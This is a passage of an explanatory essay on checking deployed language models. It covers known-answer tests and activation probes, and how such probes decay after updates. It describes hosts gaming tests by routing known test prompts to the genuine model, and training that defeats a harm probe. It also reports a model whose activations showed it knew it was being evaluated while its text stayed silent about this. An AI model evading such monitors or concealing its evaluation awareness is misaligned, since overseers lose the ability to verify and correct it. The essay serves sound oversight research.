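Moonshot released a set of such tests for companies that host its models. The set first checks that the host enforces the right settings, then runs a five-minute test of reading text in images, followed by tests of visual reasoning, hard mathematics, calling other software and programming. The mathematics test requires long answers because Moonshot says they expose memory bugs and compression damage that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, so a host is unlikely to run it hourly.

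Tests with known answers are especially useful for an alarm that is normally quiet, because its silence can also mean it has failed. To check a fraud detector, an operator can plant positives, which are made-up or past cases that should set off the alarm. If the detector catches all 60 planted cases, it probably misses fewer than 5% of cases like them, because a detector that missed one in 20 would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 60.

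### Threat image projection at airports

Airports already test baggage screeners this way. A screener may examine thousands of X-ray images without seeing a bomb, so an uneventful record is little evidence of skill. Threat image projection inserts a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener reports it, then displays a message that the threat was artificial. The UK requires threat image projection for cabin baggage, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* by QinetiQ, which has supported the program for over 20 years.

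Suppose a screener checks 1,000 bags in a shift, 20 of them with projected threats, and finds 18 of the threats. The detection rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. After ten such shifts, the margin falls to about 4 points. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) recommends, based on two studies, that airports combine enough data before judging a screener.

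It also recommended a large library of images covering the full range of prohibited items. If a screener finds 95% of guns but only 70% of bombs, a library of 160 guns and 40 bombs gives a score of 90%. A library of guns alone would give 95% and hide the missed bombs, the weakness that matters most. The paper also advised allowing for each image's difficulty, since the same knife is harder to see edge-on or in a crowded bag.

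The images also have to look real, because a screener who learns to spot artifacts in them could score well and still miss a real bomb. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes the US Federal Aviation Administration's plan to compare screeners' performance on projected and real threats. More recently, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, tested security officers with images from an international airport because some projected threats look artificial.

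People miss more threats when threats are rare, so regular projection with feedback can keep screeners alert as well as measure their performance. The results are therefore a poor guide to how screeners would perform without projection. Nurses who receive a model's alerts might also become bored, although the model itself does not.

A hospital could insert records of past patients with confirmed sepsis into its warning system, marked so that staff don't try to treat them as current patients. The records would have to pass through the same software as those of current patients. The test could then reveal a broken link to the laboratory or a wrongly set threshold. It would not reveal concept drift, because the records and their diagnoses predate the change.

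### Closer to the hammer than the hole

A known-answer test resembles the hammer test on a staybolt because someone has to choose what to test and when. Even well-chosen questions may miss the fault. If a host sends 2% of requests to a weaker model at random, a daily test of 20 requests has a 33% chance of reaching that model. If the host uses the weaker model only in the busy evening hours, a test that runs at 3 a.m. will pass every night. The hidden-time formula would then greatly underestimate how long the fault stays hidden, as it does for partly broken bolts.

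Varying the test questions and the times they are sent helps catch accidental faults, but it helps less when the host is trying to cheat. Test questions leak, and a model trained on them can repeat the answers without having the ability they were meant to measure. A host can also keep a list of known test prompts, send those to the genuine model, and send all other prompts to a cheaper one. This is like plugging a tell-tale hole with a nail, but it is harder to see from outside.

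Wu and colleagues point out that keeping the questions secret only delays the problem, because the host sees every question when it arrives. Even a newly written question may resemble earlier tests. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) instead identifies models by their answers to innocuous everyday questions, which a host would find hard to single out. Wu and colleagues are less confident of this, since a host might learn to recognize the whole type of question.

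Hosts can also make testing more expensive without targeting any particular test. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token checks there. Chauvin and colleagues do not establish why OpenAI made the change.

*FlashProve-Next* proposes a check that does not depend on test questions. The provider would commit in advance to specific weights, number formats, hidden instructions and rules for choosing tokens, then prove that the computation behind each customer's reply matched that commitment within a small tolerance. A substituted model would fail this check on ordinary requests, so the provider would gain nothing by recognizing tests. This is closer to the staybolt's drilled hole, but it needs the provider's cooperation and verifies only that the provider ran what it promised. If Anthropic had committed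 to the brevity instruction that it later withdrew from Claude Code, every proof would have been valid.

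## Reading a model's internal activity for signs of failure

A known-answer test examines a model from the outside, one question at a time. Whoever runs the model can also record the numbers it computes while producing an answer and check them for signs of trouble. Of the methods so far, this most resembles drilling a tell-tale hole in a staybolt, because the sign comes from inside the part that may be failing and is available on every request. Anthropic can do this with Claude, and anyone hosting a model with published weights can do the same, but a customer who receives only text cannot.

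### Activations and linear probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers call these numbers activations. They reflect the text so far, so the activations at the last word of a question carry information about the whole question.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the common form, which turns the total into a probability:

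p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. To find the weights, researchers run the model on questions with known answers and label each set of activations by whether the model's answer was right.

The simplest way to choose the weights uses averages. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (5, 4) on questions it got right and (1, 1) on questions it got wrong. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the weights are 4/5 and 3/5. The constant puts zero halfway between the two averages:

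score = 0.8 × (first number) + 0.6 × (second number) − 3.9.

A new question with activations (4, 2) scores 0.5, which weakly predicts a right answer. One with (2, 2) scores −1.1, which is a warning. The function σ turns these scores into 0.62 and 0.25, but an operator would have to compare these figures with real results before treating them as probabilities.

### Predicting a wrong answer before it appears

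Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used this averaging method on six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They recorded the activations at the end of each question, before the model began to answer, and then labeled its answer right or wrong against the known one. They trained the probe on trivia questions and also tested it on other subjects.

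They compared the probe with two methods that do not use the model's internal activity. In the first, the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100%. The second was a classifier trained on the model's past successes and failures, using only the wording of each question. The table gives each method's average AUC across the six models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question wording |
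|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| School math word problems | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

On average, the probe did clearly better than both alternatives on most unfamiliar subjects. On trivia, the classifier that saw only the wording did slightly better, so much of the probe's success there may come from recognizing hard questions. None of the methods worked well on the word problems, and training the probe on more trivia did not help. For the largest model, stated confidence (AUC 0.91) predicted success at simple arithmetic better than the probe did.

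An AUC of 0.84 is useful, but it is a much less reliable sign of failure than a leaking staybolt. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of right answers catches about 55% of wrong ones. With an AUC of 0.56, the same threshold catches about 14%.

This experiment predicted individual mistakes but did not follow a model as it got worse. An operator could try to detect a decline by tracking the share of replies the probe flags. With the 0.84 probe, if the share of wrong answers rose from 20% to 30%, the share flagged would rise from 19% to 23.5%. By the formula used for Claude's evaluations, about 1,200 unlabeled replies from each period would usually be enough to detect the rise. But harder questions from users would produce the same rise without any fault in the model.

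Unlike staybolt cracks, faults in a model can arise in many places, and some would also occur too late for the probe to register. The faulty token selection that put Thai words into Claude's replies in 2025 happened after the model's layers had finished computing, so a probe applied to the question before the reply begins would have given normal readings.

The highest and lowest scores suggest that the probe measures something like confidence. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Replies of "I don't know" tended to score very low. But one of the highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

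Confident mistakes are a problem for other probes too. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a linear probe's probabilities matched the actual results far better than the model's stated confidence did, but that the probe did not detect wrong answers the model gave consistently. A probe could therefore miss the wrong warehouse total that a model copies from one turn to the next as easily as a consistency score does.

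### When a probe adds little

Reading a model's activations is worthwhile only if they reveal more than its answer does. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that in ordinary text generation, a classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes that read activations. It also found that rough automatic labels could make a probe seem to detect correctness when it did not.

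In a more controlled test, a model read a list of an ant's moves on a grid and a proposed final position, which was sometimes wrong. On short paths, a probe distinguished right positions from wrong ones with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own output, so the activations contained some information that the output did not. On paths too long for the model to track, the probe scored 0.58 and the output 0.54, both close to guessing, so the activations revealed little about which positions were wrong.

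Another experiment suggests that probes may be poor at detecting a lost ability. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested a probe on step-by-step solutions and found that it missed capability gaps more often than near misses. A model that had lost an ability would presumably produce more capability gaps.

The difficulty of the question explains some of the apparent success of probes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, once the difficulty of each question was known, activations from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions of which questions it would answer correctly. They still helped to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A probe of these activations could help a system choose between two drafts of an answer, but would be less useful for judging whether this month's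 answers are worse than last month's.

Better probes may reduce some of these weaknesses. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) found that more flexible, non-linear probes beat linear ones on every model and layer it tested. However, according to *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes work reasonably well on new questions of a familiar kind but do not reliably carry over from facts to mathematics.

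### Translating activity into text

A probe gives one number for one property, which its designers must choose in advance. Other tools turn activations into words. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a middle layer's activations and shows which next token they make most likely.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert the activations into the oracle's prompt and ask about them in ordinary language. The tests in *Activation Oracles* (2025) included recovering secret words from models trained to hide them and detecting changes in behavior after further training. Detecting such changes might help an operator investigate an update that seems to have made a model worse.

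Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool made of two models. One writes a short description of an activation list, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the error for each list as

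error = 1 − cos(rebuilt, original),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. If the original is (4, 3) and the rebuilt list is (3, 4), the cosine is 24/25 and the error is 0.04.

Anthropic used the tool when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool helped reveal cases in which Claude's activations indicated that it was being evaluated but its text did not mention this. The researchers checked such findings with other methods.

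The training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the model's internal activity, whether or not every statement in them is true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that these descriptions include verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not make such claims less common. Oracles have a similar weakness. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle answers in plain text, with no sign of how certain it is.

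An oracle can also miss what it is supposed to report. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle doesn't mention a problem, the operator can't tell from that alone whether the problem is absent or the oracle is unable to put it into words. Similarly, a dry tell-tale hole may mean that the staybolt is intact or that the hole is blocked.

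Anthropic nevertheless relies on such tools to some extent. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

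Lindsey considers this work urgent because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way, so people who read only its text may miss more of what led to an answer.

The team is mainly concerned with unwanted behavior, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions, so its use of these monitors is weak evidence that they would catch a routing mistake or a lost skill. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

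### A learned link in place of a crack

Steam escapes from a staybolt's tell-tale hole because the bolt has cracked, but a probe has no such causal link to the failure it detects. Researchers chose its weights because certain activations had accompanied wrong answers in the past, and that pattern may not hold.

In the two-number example, suppose an update adds 2 to the first activation on every question, and the later layers adjust so that the answers stay the same. A question that used to produce (2, 2) now produces (4, 2). The model still gets it wrong, but the score rises from −1.1 to 0.5 and the warning disappears without the model or the probe reporting an error.

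Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often real updates cause this kind of damage. Duan trained linear probes on two small open models to recognize harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then retested the same probes after updating the models, either by quantization or with LoRA, a low-compute form of further training that adjusts a model through a small set of added weights.

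| Update | Probe tests | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA training | 1,440 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA training on a quantized model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage depended heavily on what the probe was trained to detect. Across all updates, 57% of tests of the personal-information probes showed a drop of at least 0.05, compared with 8% for the probes that separated unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. Newly trained probes typically recovered about 98% of the lost performance, so most of the information was still in the activations, but the old probes' weights were wrong for the updated models.

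None of these probes predicted whether an answer would be wrong, so the rates may differ for probes that do. A probe that still works after quantization may also be little help in detecting the harm quantization does. If quantization barely changes the activations at the end of a question, it barely changes the probe's score, even if it flips a close decision between two answers from right to wrong.

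Further training can make a probe nearly useless. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell nearly to the level of guessing within 1,500 further training steps. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model trained on coding tasks. A probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting avoided only about half of the loss.

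Some probes stay accurate much longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) compared two probe designs for predicting a model's performance during its initial training. One, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the end of training, while the other's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

*Represented but misread* (2026) examined how well information about who or what had written a text could be recovered before and after the later training that adapts a model for use. Probes placed over the text worked almost as well after that training as before. But at the position where the model forms its answer, the information became harder to recover in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. A probe placed over the text could therefore give a healthy reading while the model made poorer use of what it had read.

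Training a model against a probe can also stop the probe from working. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models to score better on a probe that detected harmful replies. When they left the probe fixed, the activations of harmful and harmless replies shifted together until the probe stopped flagging the harmful ones. A company that trained a model to score well on its own error probe might likewise stop getting warnings while the errors continued. The result would resemble the nails in J.A.B.'s staybolts, even if nobody intended it.

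### Recalibration and independent checks

The obvious remedy is to recalibrate the probe after each update. The method that takes the least work needs no labels. An operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a formula that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and applies the old probe to the converted activations. In the two-number example, the formula would subtract 2 from the first activation, which would restore the warning.

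This conversion repaired all 111 stale cases in a targeted test by Duan. A case counted as repaired if it recovered at least half the lost AUC or rose above 0.70, but many did much better. The personal-information probes, which had an AUC of 0.855 before the updates, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports that a similar conversion restored performance in all nine cases it tested.

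The method is riskier for a probe that predicts wrong answers than for one that detects phone numbers in messages, because whether an answer is wrong depends on the model. A formula fitted to imitate the old model's activations may predict whether the old model would have been right. If the update destroyed the model's knowledge of drug doses, the converted reading could look as normal as it did before.

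A correctness probe therefore needs new labels after an update, but not many. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got fairly good performance from 160 labeled questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

Newly trained probes can also help locate a fault. *LUMOS* (2026) gives a model each question with a correct answer and again with an incorrect one, then trains a probe to tell the two apart. The probe measures retained knowledge independently of what the model writes. If that measure holds steady while the model's answers get worse, the operator has reason to suspect the answer format, token selection or another late step before concluding that the model has lost the knowledge.

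Several probes are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Duan found that different kinds of LoRA update tended to damage the same probes, and an update changes the activations that every probe on the model reads. Probes at other layers may therefore add less protection than they appear to. Signals that do not use activations, such as answer length or known-answer test results, would be better backups.

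The strictest policy would be to treat every old probe as failed after a model update until it passes a test on labeled questions, just as railroads treat a bolt with a plugged tell-tale as broken. Duan recommends retesting by default after further training and quick spot checks after quantization. Duan also found that information available before an update helps predict which probes it will damage, so an operator with little time can test those first.

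A test with 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones measures an AUC near 0.80 with a margin of error of about 0.06. That would reveal a probe whose performance had fallen to chance but could easily miss a drop of 0.05. The same 200 questions would also show, without a probe, whether the model had become less accurate on them. The probe adds readings on real requests between tests.

User requests may concern subjects the test did not cover. The railroad rule also applied to missing tell-tales. If a probe had passed only on trivia, an operator who followed that rule would have to treat it as missing whenever a user asked for help with a math problem.
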